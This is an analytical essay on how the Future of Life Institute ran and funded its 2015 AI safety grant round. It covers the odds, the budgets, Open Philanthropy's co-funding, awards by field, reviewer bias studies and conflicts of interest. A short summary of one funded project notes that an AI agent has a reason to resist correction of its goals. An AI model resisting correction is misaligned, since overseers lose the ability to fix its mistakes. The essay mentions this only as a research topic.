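The Future of Life Institute (FLI) explained on its questions page that a principal investigator at a university needed signatures from the head of the department and from a "department host" whose post would outlast the grant. A postdoctoral researcher on a two-year contract could therefore lead a three-year project only if a colleague signed as host. Independent researchers needed an institution to receive the money for them, and FLI offered to suggest some.

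FLI told applicants to treat the page limit as a maximum and to write only as much as the panel needed. With six-figure grants at stake, few applicants are likely to have written only eight pages.

### External review and the panel's meeting

Outside experts confidentially assessed the full proposals before the panel met. The RFP required the panel to produce "a final rank ordering of the proposals". On its questions page, FLI wrote instead that the panel would evaluate and rank "the reviews", which suggests that panel members relied heavily on the outside experts' reports. FLI did not say whether every panel member read every proposal.

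The reading was manageable. If 16 people had shared 75 proposals, with three readers for each, each person would have read about 14 proposals. That would have been at most about 210 pages of research description, or 35 pages a week. Unlike the first-round reviewers, they could have checked whether a method would work.

The RFP required applicants to name three recommended referees, although the questions page called this "completely optional". Such suggestions help a funder find competent reviewers in an unfamiliar field, but applicants tend to suggest people who like their work. How often FLI used the suggested names is unknown.

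The RFP promised a panel of "scientists in the relevant fields", so it is unclear who judged the proposals on law and policy. Amodei is again the only member whose name is public. Howie Lempel helped with logistics while the panel made its final decisions. In its 2015 account, Open Philanthropy called the panel strong and thought it had chosen proposals on quality, without unduly favoring mainstream academics or people already working on AI safety. Its staff had good evidence for this view because they had seen the panel's written reports, but one of their advisors had also helped make the decisions.

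### The odds at each stage

About a quarter of the initial proposals advanced and about half of the finalists won grants, so an applicant's overall chance was about 0.25 × 0.49, or 12 percent. Because some finalists withdrew, the panel funded more than half of the proposals it considered. If ten withdrew, for example, it funded 37 of 65, or 57 percent.

The success rate was lower measured in dollars than in applications. The awards listed in the Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016) add up to about $6.7 million, or 6 percent of the $105 million that applicants had requested. FLI gave the total as $7.1 million in the same report and did not explain the difference. With either total, the average award was slightly more than half the average request. Smaller requests may have been more likely to win funding, and finalists or the panel may have reduced the larger ones.

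The panel may have used its power to adjust budgets. Seven of the 32 project grants were for exactly $200,000, and a budget built up from salaries, travel and overhead seldom comes to such a round number. The panel or FLI may have set that figure, though some applicants may have aimed for it.

### The three-year payment rule

FLI had to pay out Musk's gift at $2 million a year, so it could not fund projects in ranked order until the $6 million ran out. Applicants could ask for one, two or three years of support, and most spread their budgets evenly over the period. A one-year project used part of the first year's $2 million but none of the money for later years.

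In an invented example, the panel approves three-year projects costing $1.5 million a year, two-year projects costing $300,000 a year, and one-year projects costing $200,000.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-year projects | $1,500,000 | $1,500,000 | $1,500,000 | $4,500,000 |
| Two-year projects | $300,000 | $300,000 | $0 | $600,000 |
| One-year projects | $200,000 | $0 | $0 | $200,000 |
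| Paid out | $2,000,000 | $1,800,000 | $1,500,000 | $5,300,000 |
| Left over | $0 | $200,000 | $500,000 | $700,000 |

FLI has $700,000 left, but the next project in the ranking gets nothing because it needs money in the first year, and FLI has already committed all of that year's $2 million. A panel in this position might choose a weaker three-year project that fits the payment schedule over a good one-year project.

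FLI's renewal rules allowed a committee to increase a successful grant in later years, which would have used some of the leftover money. This was only a partial remedy, because it would not have helped a researcher who fell just below the funding line in June 2015.

Lempel's better remedy was to ask applicants with one- or two-year projects whether they could take the same money over three years. In the example, the short projects cost a total of $800,000. Spread over three years, they use about $267,000 a year instead of $500,000 in the first year, and FLI can spend the remaining $700,000 on more three-year projects. Many of the real applicants whom Open Philanthropy approached agreed to this. Lempel and Dewey later thought that about ten projects would probably have lost some of their value without Lempel's work on their budgets.

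At least one short project kept its schedule. *New funding for AI Impacts* (Grace, 2015) reported a $49,310 grant for one year's work on AI Impacts, a research project at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

Some recipients said the rule also complicated their plans, because FLI issued its multi-year grants as a series of one-year grants. The professor with the drone monitor, for example, would have had to offer a doctoral student three years of work after receiving money for only one. Open Philanthropy concluded in 2017 that true multi-year grants would have made it easier for researchers to hire and get their universities' approval, though it considered this a minor lesson.

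### Open Philanthropy's $1,186,000

Open Philanthropy had told FLI of its plans in about May, to help FLI prepare for the second round and to show good faith. Open Philanthropy had also considered whether someone might raise the $6 million cap if the proposals were better than expected, but decided this was unlikely.

At the panel's meeting, representatives of the Open Philanthropy Project concentrated on the proposals whose funding depended on how much it gave. It settled on $1,186,000, which it said was enough to fund all the proposals the panel judged strongest. Such a precise figure suggests that someone added up the budgets of particular projects. If its account is right, the final funding line depended on which proposals the panel considered strongest as well as on the size of the budget. But the panel presumably knew that more money might come, and this may have influenced how many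 proposals it put in the strongest group.

The grant also eased the payment problem, because Open Philanthropy's money could go to shorter projects. If an outside funder in the example had paid the $800,000 for the short projects, all of Musk's money could have gone to three-year ones. Total research funding would have risen by $1.5 million, from $5.3 million to $6.8 million.

FLI's 2015 spending fits this explanation. It paid out about $2.6 million in AI research grants that year, more than the $2 million a year that Musk's gift allowed, so Open Philanthropy's money probably covered at least part of the difference.

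The Future of Life Institute announced the winners at the beginning of July, before Open Philanthropy's grant was final. Its press release, *$11M AI safety research program launched*, named Open Philanthropy as a funder, but Good Ventures' *Future of Life Institute* dates the award to August. Open Philanthropy had expected more time to review the release and blamed itself for not making this clear.

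### The projects below the line

About eight of the 37 winners had been "below the bar" when Open Philanthropy decided to recommend its grant. If FLI had funded only the other 29, a finalist's chance of funding would have been about 39 percent instead of 49.

In 2015, Open Philanthropy thought it "very unlikely" that the eight projects its grant paid for would otherwise have been funded in the round. By 2017, it found it plausible that the panel would have kept some of them by giving other projects less. If the whole $1,186,000 went to the eight, they received about $148,000 each on average. Keeping all of them within Musk's $6 million would have meant cutting the other 29 projects' funding by roughly a fifth, while keeping three would have meant a cut of about 7 percent. The later, more cautious view seems right, because the panel could make such cuts and FLI expected its reviewers to prefer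 many small grants to a few large ones.

The payment rule adds to the uncertainty. Without Lempel's work on the budgets and Open Philanthropy's flexible money, FLI might have left some of Musk's money unspent in the later years. The panel might then have dropped more than eight projects, or different ones.

It is also unclear how many of the four winners whom Amodei had helped through the first round were among these eight. Open Philanthropy's involvement may have decided the outcome for eight projects if all four were, or for 12, about a third of the winners, if none were.

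Open Philanthropy thought some of the 37 were relatively likely to have found money elsewhere, but doubted that most would have. It did not see this as a serious objection to the grant, since it also wanted the round as a whole to succeed.

### The advice to ask for less

Between the rounds, FLI encouraged finalists to request amounts at the bottom of the RFP's range of $100,000 to $500,000. Open Philanthropy reported that FLI, on the advice of the first round's AI reviewers, had told finalists that proposals for less than $100,000 were more likely to win.

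FLI's email, which GiveWell quotes in a footnote, is slightly less specific. FLI wrote that it expected a much higher success rate for $250,000 projects than for $500,000 ones, and another significant increase at $100,000. The quoted passage does not mention requests below $100,000, but it ends by urging applicants to do "whatever you can to lower your project's budget", and an applicant who took this seriously could easily have asked for less. Ten of the 32 project grants were for less than $100,000.

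FLI's prediction makes sense arithmetically. With $6 million and no center to pay for, FLI could fund 12 projects at $500,000, 24 at $250,000 or 60 at $100,000. If all 75 finalists had asked for the same amount, their chances would have been 16, 32 and 80 percent. In each case, the average award per finalist, counting those who got nothing, would have been $80,000 ($6 million divided by 75). Smaller budgets would therefore have spread the money among more people without making a full proposal worth more, on average, to its applicant.

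FLI reassured applicants that its low overhead rate meant a grant would go further than one of the same size from a US federal agency. It also said it hoped to offer follow-up grants soon, though applicants could not count on them.

The advice would have been awkward for the professor with the drone monitor. Her budget was $80,000 a year, mostly for the student's pay, and a total of $100,000 over three years would have given her about $33,000 a year. Open Philanthropy later noted with some surprise that many of the funded three-year projects cost about $60,000 a year, less than it would expect a single graduate student to cost. She could have kept her budget and accepted a lower chance of funding, or cut it and paid the student partly from another grant.

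Small budgets therefore suited theorists who worked alone and professors who already had students and money. They may also have worked against FLI's rule on recast research, because a grant too small to pay for a new student is easiest to spend on work the laboratory is already doing.

Open Philanthropy's technical advisors heard that some applicants were unhappy about the decision to lower the average grant so that FLI could fund more projects. Open Philanthropy thought FLI could have explained the advice better. It resolved to ask people in the field to comment on draft messages to applicants in any future competition.

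### Overhead and withdrawals

Universities add overhead to research grants to pay for buildings and administration, and FLI capped it at 15 percent. If that means 15 percent of direct costs, a $250,000 grant leaves about $217,000 for research. At an assumed federal rate of 55 percent, the same research would need a grant of about $337,000. The cap let FLI fund more research with the same money, but it gave universities a reason to object. Some applicants did not know whether or when to negotiate with their university about the cap. FLI told them they could ask it for the names of other organizations that might administer the grant.

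Some finalists withdrew between the rounds, including several from leading institutions whose proposals Open Philanthropy considered strong. Open Philanthropy never had the chance to ask them why. Other finalists who were thinking of withdrawing had told it they were concerned about the long proposals, the modest sums and the pressure to ask for less, but none of them withdrew.

Open Philanthropy guessed that the same problem may have driven away the finalists who did leave. This is plausible, because a 15-page proposal takes about as much work for $100,000 as for $500,000, and researchers at leading institutions probably had other places to apply. But finalists could also have left because their universities rejected the overhead cap, or because eight weeks was too short.

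Open Philanthropy also suggested that the problem may partly explain why the funded projects included somewhat less work than it expected on deep learning, the use of many-layered neural networks, then at the forefront of AI research. That guess is weaker because deep learning researchers may have sent few initial proposals, or the reviewers may have rejected the ones they sent, and nobody can check either possibility without the losing proposals.

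## Which kinds of projects were funded

Since the losing proposals are secret, the list of winners is the best evidence of what the reviewers favored. The Future of Life Institute's 2015 annual report lists the recipient, title and amount of each of the 37 awards: 32 project grants, one center grant, and four grants for conferences and education.

### The amounts

The 32 project grants totaled $4,756,023. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, received the largest, $342,727. Kaj Sotala received the smallest, $20,000, for his project on concept learning. The median was about $130,000, close to the bottom of the range in the RFP, as one would expect after FLI urged finalists to ask for less.

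The round funded one center, a joint Oxford-Cambridge center on AI policy proposed by Nick Bostrom. It received $1.5 million, the most the RFP allowed and more than the 17 smallest project grants combined.

With the center and the $448,807 for conferences and education, the awards add up to $6,704,830. None of FLI's totals matches this. Kumar gave "about $7 million" in the July announcement, the annual report lists both $7 million and $7.1 million, and FLI's web page about the round lists $6.5 million. The "$11M" in the headline of FLI's press release must include the $4 million of Musk's gift that FLI was keeping for later.

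The $7.1 million may be the money FLI had available. Musk's $6 million and Open Philanthropy's $1,186,000 add up to $7,186,000, about $481,000 more than the listed awards. FLI could have kept the difference to increase successful grants later, or the three-year payment rule could have left some of it unspent. The $6.5 million is almost exactly the listed total minus one $200,000 grant. The amounts in the annual report were only recommendations, so a grant could have fallen through, but the web page still counts 37 recipients. The percentages below use $6,704,830, the only total a reader can check award by award.

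### The awards by field

The table places each award in one group based on the main problem described in its title and public summary, regardless of the applicant's department or methods. For example, Ramana Kumar of Cambridge proposed using proof-checking software to study AI that modifies itself, so his project is under advanced AI rather than verification. FLI's web page has no summaries for Francesca Rossi's and Heather Roff's projects, so the table sorts them mainly by title.

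| Group | Awards | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Verification and guarantees of accuracy | Ermon $250,000; Platzer $200,000; Aiken $100,813 | $550,813 |
| Robustness, anomaly detection and security | Liang $255,160; Dietterich $200,000; Ziebart $134,247; Li $121,642; Rubinstein $98,532 | $809,581 |
| Learning human values and intentions | Russell $342,727; Evans $227,212; Ouyang $99,750; Christiano $50,000; Sotala $20,000 | $739,689 |
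| Explanation of AI decisions | Veloso $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Ethics built into AI systems | Rossi $275,000; Conitzer $200,000; Weld $200,000 | $675,000 |
| Control of superintelligent, self-modifying or other advanced AI | Fallenstein $250,000; Steunebrink $196,650; Herd $98,400; Weller $50,000; Ramana Kumar $36,750 | $631,800 |
| Economics and markets | Parkes $200,000; Wellman $200,000; Webb $76,318 | $476,318 |
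| Law, weapons and research ethics | Roff $136,918; Wooldridge $125,000; Asaro $116,974 | $378,892 |
| Forecasting and strategy | Cotton-Barratt $119,670; Baum $100,000; Grace $49,310; Selman $24,950 | $293,930 |
| Policy center | Bostrom $1,500,000 | $1,500,000 |
| Conferences and education | Wallach $180,000; Salamon $111,757; Steinhardt $88,050; Vardi $69,000 | $448,807 |

Several of these classifications are debatable. Long Ouyang proposed a tool that writes programs from a user's examples. His project is under values and intentions because he wanted the tool to work out what the user meant, but it could also count as programming research. Michael Wellman studied how trading algorithms might destabilize financial markets, which is as much computer science as economics.

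The project money was spread widely, with the largest group, robustness, receiving 17 percent. The two groups concerned mainly with advanced future AI (control, and forecasting and strategy) together received about 19 percent of the project money. Together with Bostrom's center, they received 36 percent of all the money. Most of the other projects could qualify for the priority FLI had promised only as near-term work that might be a first step.

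The average grant was $225,000 for building ethics into AI systems and only about $73,000 for forecasting and strategy. The difference may reflect costs more than the reviewers' enthusiasm. Katja Grace explained that her $49,310 and a further $8,700 from FHI were enough to pay a part-time researcher until September 2016, with a little left over for workshops and the website. A professor who needs a doctoral student requires a larger grant.

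The next table compares the awards with the split FLI expected. It counts the first six groups as computer science. It puts forecasting with policy because the RFP described the centers' subject as AI policy, "including forecasting".

| Area | Expected share | Share awarded | Amount awarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 50% | 54% | $3,606,883 |
| Policy | 20% | 27% | $1,793,930 |
| Law, ethics and economics | 15% | 13% | $855,210 |
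| Education | 15% | 7% | $448,807 |

The match is fairly close except in education, but it depends on how the projects are sorted. The Future of Life Institute's request for proposals listed machine ethics, such as how a self-driving car should weigh a small risk of injury against a large material cost, under law and ethics. If the three projects on building ethics into AI systems are counted there, the share for computer science falls to 44 percent and the share for law, ethics and economics rises to 23 percent.

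Education did worse than expected under any reasonable sorting of the grants. The 7 percent figure is generous because it counts Wendell Wallach's three expert workshops and Moshe Vardi's one-day summit in Washington on AI and jobs. Only two awards, totaling 3 percent of the money, were for teaching. Anna Salamon planned to train 45 promising AI students in careful reasoning, and Jacob Steinhardt's grant was for a summer program for gifted high school students. FLI may have received few good education proposals, but it has never published the number of applications in each area.

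### Five contrasting projects

André Platzer of Carnegie Mellon University received $200,000 for work that resembles the drone monitor in the invented proposal. He studies cyber-physical systems, in which software controls something that moves, such as a car, an aircraft or a surgical robot. Software makes decisions one at a time, but a car moves continuously between them, so a proof that the car is safe has to cover both the decisions and the physics. Platzer's team contributed to KeYmaera X, a program for building such proofs. The Future of Life Institute's *Faster Verification of AI-based Cyber-physical Systems* describes the possible harm from decisions that are "sometimes systematically unsafe". The institute's *How to Create AI That Can Safely Navigate Our World* (2018) suggests that the next generation of cyber-physical systems could cut crashes by 90 percent if engineers implement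 them correctly.

Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University also received $200,000, for work on AI that has to act in situations its designers did not foresee. One of his starting points was conformal prediction, a method that gives a set of possible answers with a known error rate, as long as new cases resemble the old ones. He proposed to add a measure of how unusual each new case is. A program trained on 50 species of insect could then detect that a fifty-first is unlike any of them, instead of confidently giving it the wrong name. For systems that take actions, he proposed that the system first avoid unsafe outcomes and only then look for the most useful action. When unsure, it would ask a person for help.

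Russell's project was about how a machine can find out what people want. It built on inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers a person's goals from their actions. Russell wanted to develop this into a cooperative game in which the person and the machine can do different things. He also wanted the machine to allow for human limitations. For example, it should not conclude from people's failure to cure cancer that they don't care about curing it. Owain Evans of Oxford, who received $227,212, worked on a similar problem. Most existing algorithms assumed that people choose the best means to their ends, so an algorithm might infer that someone who put off an unpleasant job did not want it done.

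Benja Fallenstein of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) received $250,000 for much more abstract work on AI that surpasses people at most mental tasks. No such system existed to experiment on, so Fallenstein proposed studying simplified mathematical models. The proposal compared this to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's work on the rocket equation in 1903, long before anyone could build a rocket that reached space. One problem was how to design a "corrigible" agent, which lets its programmers correct mistakes in its goals. An agent normally has a reason to resist, because it is less likely to achieve its present goal if someone replaces that goal. Another problem was what happens to an AI's goal when its picture of the world changes. For example, an AI told to protect people might later come to describe the world entirely in terms of particles, and it would then have to work out which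 particles make up people.

Heather Roff of the University of Denver received $136,918 to study how to keep AI-driven weapons under "meaningful human control". Her project was the furthest of the five from computer science. Platzer can check a proof, but the test of Roff's work would be whether governments and lawyers found her account of control usable. An AI professor on the panel would have had little experience judging that.

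Some of the winners disagreed with one another. Bart Selman of Cornell wrote that AI researchers generally agreed that AI would reach human level within one or two decades. Owen Cotton-Barratt of the Centre for Effective Altruism expected that superintelligent systems would probably not need attention for many years. Bas Steunebrink of IDSIA, a Swiss AI laboratory, argued that the usual attempts to prove self-improving machines safe ran into paradoxes and ended up "not proving much at all". He proposed letting a machine make small, reversible changes to itself and keep those that experience supported. The panel gave him $196,650. It also gave Ramana Kumar $36,750 to build models using partial solutions to the same paradoxes.

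A panel from one school of thought would probably not have funded both, although the actual reviewers may just have pushed for their own favorites. Open Philanthropy had hoped for this breadth because it thought nobody could yet say with confidence which research would matter. It favored, "with low confidence", work on transparency, reasoning about one's own reasoning, robustness to changed conditions, well-calibrated uncertainty and forecasting. It was glad that the funded projects covered all of these, though its own advisor Dario Amodei had helped choose the winners.

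### Mainstream academics and the AI safety community

Most of the winners were established academics. Of the 37 awards, 29 went to people FLI listed at universities, including five at Stanford. Dietterich was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scientific society, and Manuela Veloso was a past president. Rossi was president of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence. Although FLI's call was international, 28 awards went to people at American institutions.

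The people already working on AI safety were a much smaller group, and many were connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. In its 2017 update, Open Philanthropy counted eight awards to people or organizations in that community, but didn't name them. It also mentioned one award to the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning skills, and one to a summer program that the center ran. If the eight don't include these two, the total is ten awards, or 27 percent.

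By a rough count, at least seven awards went to people at organizations whose main purpose was AI risk, effective altruism or rationality training: two at MIRI, one at the Centre for Effective Altruism, one for Bostrom's center, one for Evans's project at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, and two for rationality training. Together they received about 35 percent of the money, nearly two thirds of which went to Bostrom's center. If that award is excluded from the total, the other six received 16 percent of the remaining money. This count leaves out independent researchers such as Sotala, who learned about the grants through LessWrong and received his through a research non-profit.

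Open Philanthropy's judgment that the panel had not "unduly" favored either group is hard to test with these numbers. Seven or ten awards could be a high success rate for the safety community if it submitted 20 proposals, but a low one if it submitted 100. Even a high rate would not prove favoritism, because FLI's call was about the subject these people already worked on, while a machine learning professor had to learn about it first, or at least learn to describe her work in its terms. Open Philanthropy could make the comparison because it had seen the rejected proposals, but it said it could not share them.

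The division into two camps is also rather crude. Evans was both a researcher at a major university and a member of the safety community, and Russell's proposal addressed the same problem as his. FLI hoped to create more people with both backgrounds, so an award to one of them is hard to count as favoring either camp.

### Deep learning

Open Philanthropy noted that deep learning was "somewhat under-represented" among the winners. Only two public summaries mention it explicitly. Fuxin Li of the Georgia Institute of Technology received $121,642 to study when a deep network would be wrong. Such networks had become very good at recognizing objects, but tiny changes to an image, invisible to people, could make them fail. Li wanted the network to estimate how reliable its answer was, so that a robot using it could avoid a dangerous maneuver. Sotala proposed to use deep learning to teach AI systems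 moral concepts similar to people's. The two grants totaled $141,642, about 4 percent of the computer science money.

This count is somewhat low, because other projects were about machine learning in general. Percy Liang of Stanford, for instance, wanted learning systems to remain reliable when conditions change and to detect their own failures, and some of that work could apply to deep networks. Seth Herd of the University of Colorado worked with a neural network model of human motivation. Still, one project on the failures of deep networks was not much for a funder who wanted to make the most advanced AI of 2015 safer.

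The reason there was so little deep learning is less clear. The pressure on budgets may have driven some applicants away, as Open Philanthropy suggested. The call for proposals may also have discouraged them earlier, because it excluded work that only made AI more capable, which was what most deep learning researchers were then trying to do. FLI also wanted to avoid duplicating corporate funding, and large technology companies were already paying for a lot of deep learning. Any of these could explain the gap even if the reviewers did not have a low opinion of the field.

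### Whether reviewers preferred familiar work

Much of the money went to professors extending methods they already knew, such as proofs, probabilistic reasoning and game theory. Two years later, Open Philanthropy was somewhat more worried that some proposals addressed AI safety in name only and continued work the researchers would have done anyway. But the panel also funded MIRI's abstract models, a plan to have some AI agents police others, and Paul Christiano's proposal for AI that acts as its operator would have wanted if asked. The awards therefore seem to fit only partly with the common suspicion that expert reviewers reward work that resembles their own and looks likely to succeed.

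Neither set of examples shows a preference without the rejected proposals for comparison. At the round's overall success rate of 12 percent, about 40 applications would have produced the five funded projects on the control of advanced AI. But the same five could have come from 20 applications, a success rate of 25 percent, or from 80, a rate of about 6 percent. The list of winners also depends on which topics the call suggested and which finalists withdrew, neither of which the reviewers controlled.

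An experiment can avoid this problem, because the experimenters see every proposal and decide who reads it. *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) reports one run inside a real competition at an American medical school for research on diseases of the hormone system. The experimenters collected 150 single-author proposals, averaging about six pages, and recruited 142 of the university's researchers to evaluate them. Some evaluators had published on these diseases, some had only written papers with people who had, and some had no connection with the subject.

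Each evaluator received 15 randomly assigned proposals, which produced 2,130 evaluations, or about 14 per proposal. The evaluators scored each proposal from 1 to 10 for its likely impact on patients, care or research. They did not know who had written the proposals or who else was scoring them.

Boudreau and colleagues measured how close an evaluator was to a proposal by comparing the standard medical keywords that described the proposal with those of the evaluator's own publications. They measured a proposal's novelty as the share of its keyword pairs that had never appeared together in PubMed, a database of some 21 million articles.

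Evaluators gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own work. The closest evaluators scored proposals 1.1 points lower than the most distant ones, a large gap compared with the standard deviation of 1.7 points after accounting for differences between proposals and between evaluators. Evaluators were assigned at random, so differences in proposal quality cannot explain the gap. Boudreau and colleagues think this is probably because experts notice more about a proposal in their own area, and much of what they notice is flaws. The scores were not consistent with evaluators protecting their own interests.

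Very novel proposals also received lower scores, and the effect was about as large. Among less novel proposals, a little more novelty raised the score. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues called this a bias for "normal science", meaning work within an accepted framework, in the title of an earlier draft, *The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science* (2012). The evidence for this effect is weaker because researchers cannot randomly assign novelty to proposals. They could not rule out that highly novel projects are less likely to pay off, in which case the evaluators were right to mark them down.

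Contrary to the suspicion, reviewers in this experiment did not favor work that was familiar to them personally, although they did dislike work that was new to science. The experiment did not test whether reviewers favor work that looks likely to succeed, because they scored impact and not feasibility.

If FLI's reviewers behaved the same way, the two effects would have worked against each other. A professor who works on software verification, for example, would have been strict with a verification proposal because he could see its weak points, and strict with a proposal like Fallenstein's because it fit no established field. If the effects were similar in size, they could roughly cancel out. A verification proposal reviewed by a lawyer might have done better than either.

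There are good reasons not to apply the medical numbers directly to FLI's round. FLI's reviewers saw the applicants' names and publications, so established researchers could benefit from their reputations, which the medical experiment prevented. The medical evaluators worked alone, but FLI's panel discussed the proposals together, so one member who understood an unusual project could have persuaded the others. FLI had also told reviewers to accept risk if the potential benefit was high enough. Few, if any, of the medical proposals can have been as unfamiliar to their evaluators as a plan to control superintelligence was to most computer scientists in 2015.

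The tendency of closer experts to score more strictly probably matters most in fields where FLI had few specialists. Boudreau and colleagues estimated that using only the closest experts' scores would have changed a proposal's rank by more than 30 places out of 150, on average. FLI chose reviewers by expertise, so most computer science proposals presumably had reviewers who were fairly close to the topic and therefore fairly strict. If the panel had no specialist in weapons policy, Roff's proposal would have had more lenient reviewers.

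## Conflicts of interest among reviewers, applicants, organizers and funders

Specialists who can spot the weak points in a proposal often know its author. They may have written papers together, worked in the same department or competed for the same grants. A personal, professional or financial tie is a conflict of interest if it could sway someone's judgment of the proposal. Reviewers with a conflict usually recuse themselves, meaning they withdraw from judging that proposal. People with conflicts can still judge fairly, so none of the ties described below is evidence of favoritism.

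### Why a small field produces conflicts

Conflicts are common even in large fields. In *Peer reviewers' dilemmas*, some grant reviewers in the medical humanities and social sciences said it was almost impossible not to know people in their field. One reviewer simply told the funder that they knew the principal investigator. Another worried about giving a familiar applicant a higher score and then having to judge a stranger on the written proposal alone.

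*Non-Financial Conflicts of Interest in Academic Grant Evaluation* reports interviews with 98 reviewers and applicants in a French program for hospital research. Sixty had encountered a non-financial conflict, personally or through others. They mostly described loyalty to a discipline, but 28 had experienced or suspected rivalry or cronyism. A conflict can therefore hurt an applicant as well as help one. Teplitskiy, Acuna and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Structure of Consensus in Scientific Review*, found that journal reviewers were kinder to authors close to them in the co-authorship network.

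Conflicts of interest are harder to avoid when fewer specialists can judge a proposal. Suppose only four people can judge a proposal on self-modifying AI, and each has an even chance of having worked with the applicant recently. A funder that wants three reviewers without conflicts would find them only 5 times in 16. With 40 qualified people, it would almost always find three.

In a new field, the few people qualified to review proposals are also likely to want grants. *The Costs of Competition in Distributing Scarce Research Funds* (2024) cites studies in which applicants who also served as reviewers did better than applicants with stronger publication records. Fellow reviewers may have favored them, or they may have learned from reviewing how to write a good proposal. FLI has not said whether any of its 16 reviewers applied in 2015.

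### The documented ties

Five people had a known tie to the round that an outsider might ask about.

| Person | Tie | Money involved |
|---|---|---|
| Stuart Russell | FLI's scientific advisory board; helped draft the research priorities | $342,727 grant |
| Francesca Rossi | FLI's scientific advisory board | $275,000 grant |
| Nick Bostrom | FLI's scientific advisory board | $1,500,000 center grant |
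| Daniel Dewey | Helped FLI run the round; at Bostrom's institute in early 2015 | $1,727,212 for Bostrom and Owain Evans |
| Dario Amodei | Review panel; advisor to Open Philanthropy | Open Philanthropy's $1,186,000 |

The Future of Life Institute's *January 2015 Newsletter* (2015) welcomed Rossi to the advisory board and told researchers when they could apply for grants. Russell was also a member, and FLI's annual report calls him "FLI's Stuart Russell". Gizmodo's *Prominent Scientists Sign Letter of Warning About AI Risks*, which covered FLI's open letter of January 2015, lists Bostrom and Elon Musk as members, so Musk, the donor, sat on the same board as three of the grant winners. Neither FLI nor Open Philanthropy describes Musk as having any part in the selection.

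The three advisors' awards come to about 32 percent of the money FLI listed. Most of that was for Bostrom's center. Russell and Rossi won the two largest project grants, which together made up 13 percent of the project money.

A seat on the advisory board was probably a weak tie to FLI. Stephen Hawking and the astronomer Martin Rees also had seats, and FLI may have valued such members' reputations at least as much as their time. Russell and Rossi were leading figures in AI who might well have won large grants from a funder they had no ties to. But a reviewer who knew that an applicant advised FLI might have hesitated to give a low score.

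Russell had a closer tie through his work on the research priorities. According to FHI, he, Max Tegmark and Dewey wrote the first draft of the open letter and the priorities document, which became the basis of the grant program. He therefore helped describe the research that FLI would support before he applied for money to do some of it. This gave him little inside knowledge, since FLI published the document before the call, but a proposal that shared his view of the problems would naturally look on topic. FLI could hardly have avoided this, because it needed a respected AI researcher to help write the document and also wanted respected AI researchers to apply.

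Dewey's position is harder to describe because it is unclear who employed him. Early in 2015, FHI listed him as affiliated with it and with the Oxford Martin School, another part of the university. On the day of the announcement, Vanian (2015), in *Why Elon Musk is donating millions to make artificial intelligence safer*, called him an FLI program officer who oversaw the grants. He may have left Oxford by then. If he held both posts, he was helping to run a competition in which his own institute's director won the largest award. FHI was also a minor funder, since it too supported Grace's project, AI Impacts.

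Neither FLI nor Open Philanthropy lists Dewey as a reviewer, but an administrator can still affect the outcome, for example by choosing who reads which proposal. No published description of his duties is detailed enough to show whether he did this. By 2017 he worked for Open Philanthropy and was helping to assess the round he had helped run.

Amodei sat on the panel while he was advising a prospective funder. Both roles mostly required him to judge the proposals accurately, but the hope of more money may have given his opinion extra weight, as it may have in the first round. Open Philanthropy did not mention ties between him and particular applicants in either of its accounts, though it disclosed that Jacob Steinhardt, one of the winners, was among its advisors by 2017.

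### FLI as both judge and fundraiser

FLI also had a conflict of interest as an organization, because it both judged proposals and raised money. Open Philanthropy first noticed this conflict during the first round. It saw a "built-in tension" of this kind with any potential grantee, so it did not treat the problem as unique to FLI.

The tension was probably greatest near the funding line. Projects at the top of the ranking would get Musk's money whatever Open Philanthropy decided. Open Philanthropy's money would fund the projects just below them, so it most needed to know about those projects' weaknesses. But FLI also had the most reason to praise these projects, since praise might persuade Open Philanthropy to give another $1 million, enough to fund several that would otherwise be rejected.

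Open Philanthropy felt that FLI had sometimes not pointed out certain issues clearly enough, or that the wish to raise money had interfered with clear communication. It did not say what the issues were. It encountered further problems later in the round, which it called smaller or more ambiguous, and it considered all these problems minor compared with FLI's strengths.

Open Philanthropy could read the proposals and the panel's reports, which greatly limited the possible damage, but checking them took time. Howie Lempel, its main contact with FLI, spent substantial time on the round and was more confident that it had been worth the money than that it had been worth his time.

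### FLI's safeguards and the agencies' rules

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) described three precautions on its questions page, each of which helps with a different problem. It used external reviewers, who had less reason than FLI's own volunteers to favor FLI's friends, although a professor from outside FLI could still be an applicant's former student. It kept reviewers' names secret to protect them from pressure, so a junior researcher could give a low score to Thomas Dietterich, the president of the field's main scientific society, without worrying about the next job application. Secrecy did nothing about a reviewer's own loyalties. FLI also allowed only one full proposal per PI or closely associated group, which kept any one group from filling the second round, though two people at the same institute could still win.

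FLI's call for proposals and its questions page contain no recusal rule, and Open Philanthropy did not mention one in its accounts of 2015 and 2017. FLI may still have had one, since a funder can put such a rule in private instructions to reviewers, and FLI has not published any instructions. FLI also promised in its call that peer review would be like that of the major US science agencies, which require reviewers to declare conflicts.

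*The CTSA External Reviewer Exchange Consortium (CEREC)* summarizes the conflict-of-interest rule at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. The NIH bars reviewers from judging a proposal if they would benefit financially from the grant, work at the applicant's institution, or have had a professional relationship in the past three years, such as collaboration or mentoring, with anyone in a major role on the project. NSF similarly asks applicants to list their recent co-authors and their thesis advisors so that its staff can avoid sending them the proposal.

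FLI had the information to apply rules like these. Applicants had to send full publication lists, so an administrator could have checked whether any of their co-authors were reviewers. Applicants could also recommend reviewers, but FLI's instructions did not invite them to name people who should not see their work, such as a rival.

Under the NIH's rule, a reviewer from Stanford could not have judged any of the five winning proposals from Stanford. But the rule would not have covered most of the ties in the table, because it deals with reviewers and applicants. Russell, Rossi and Bostrom had ties to the organizer, Dewey helped to run the competition, and Amodei advised a funder. To deal with these conflicts, FLI would have needed a separate rule for its own staff and advisors, such as barring advisors from applying or having someone outside FLI handle their proposals.

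The reviewer exchange was created because reviewers without conflicts were scarce. When a university reviews proposals for its own seed grants, nearly all the experts nearby work at the applicant's institution, so members of the exchange recruit reviewers from one another. A new field cannot do this because it has no second group of specialists.

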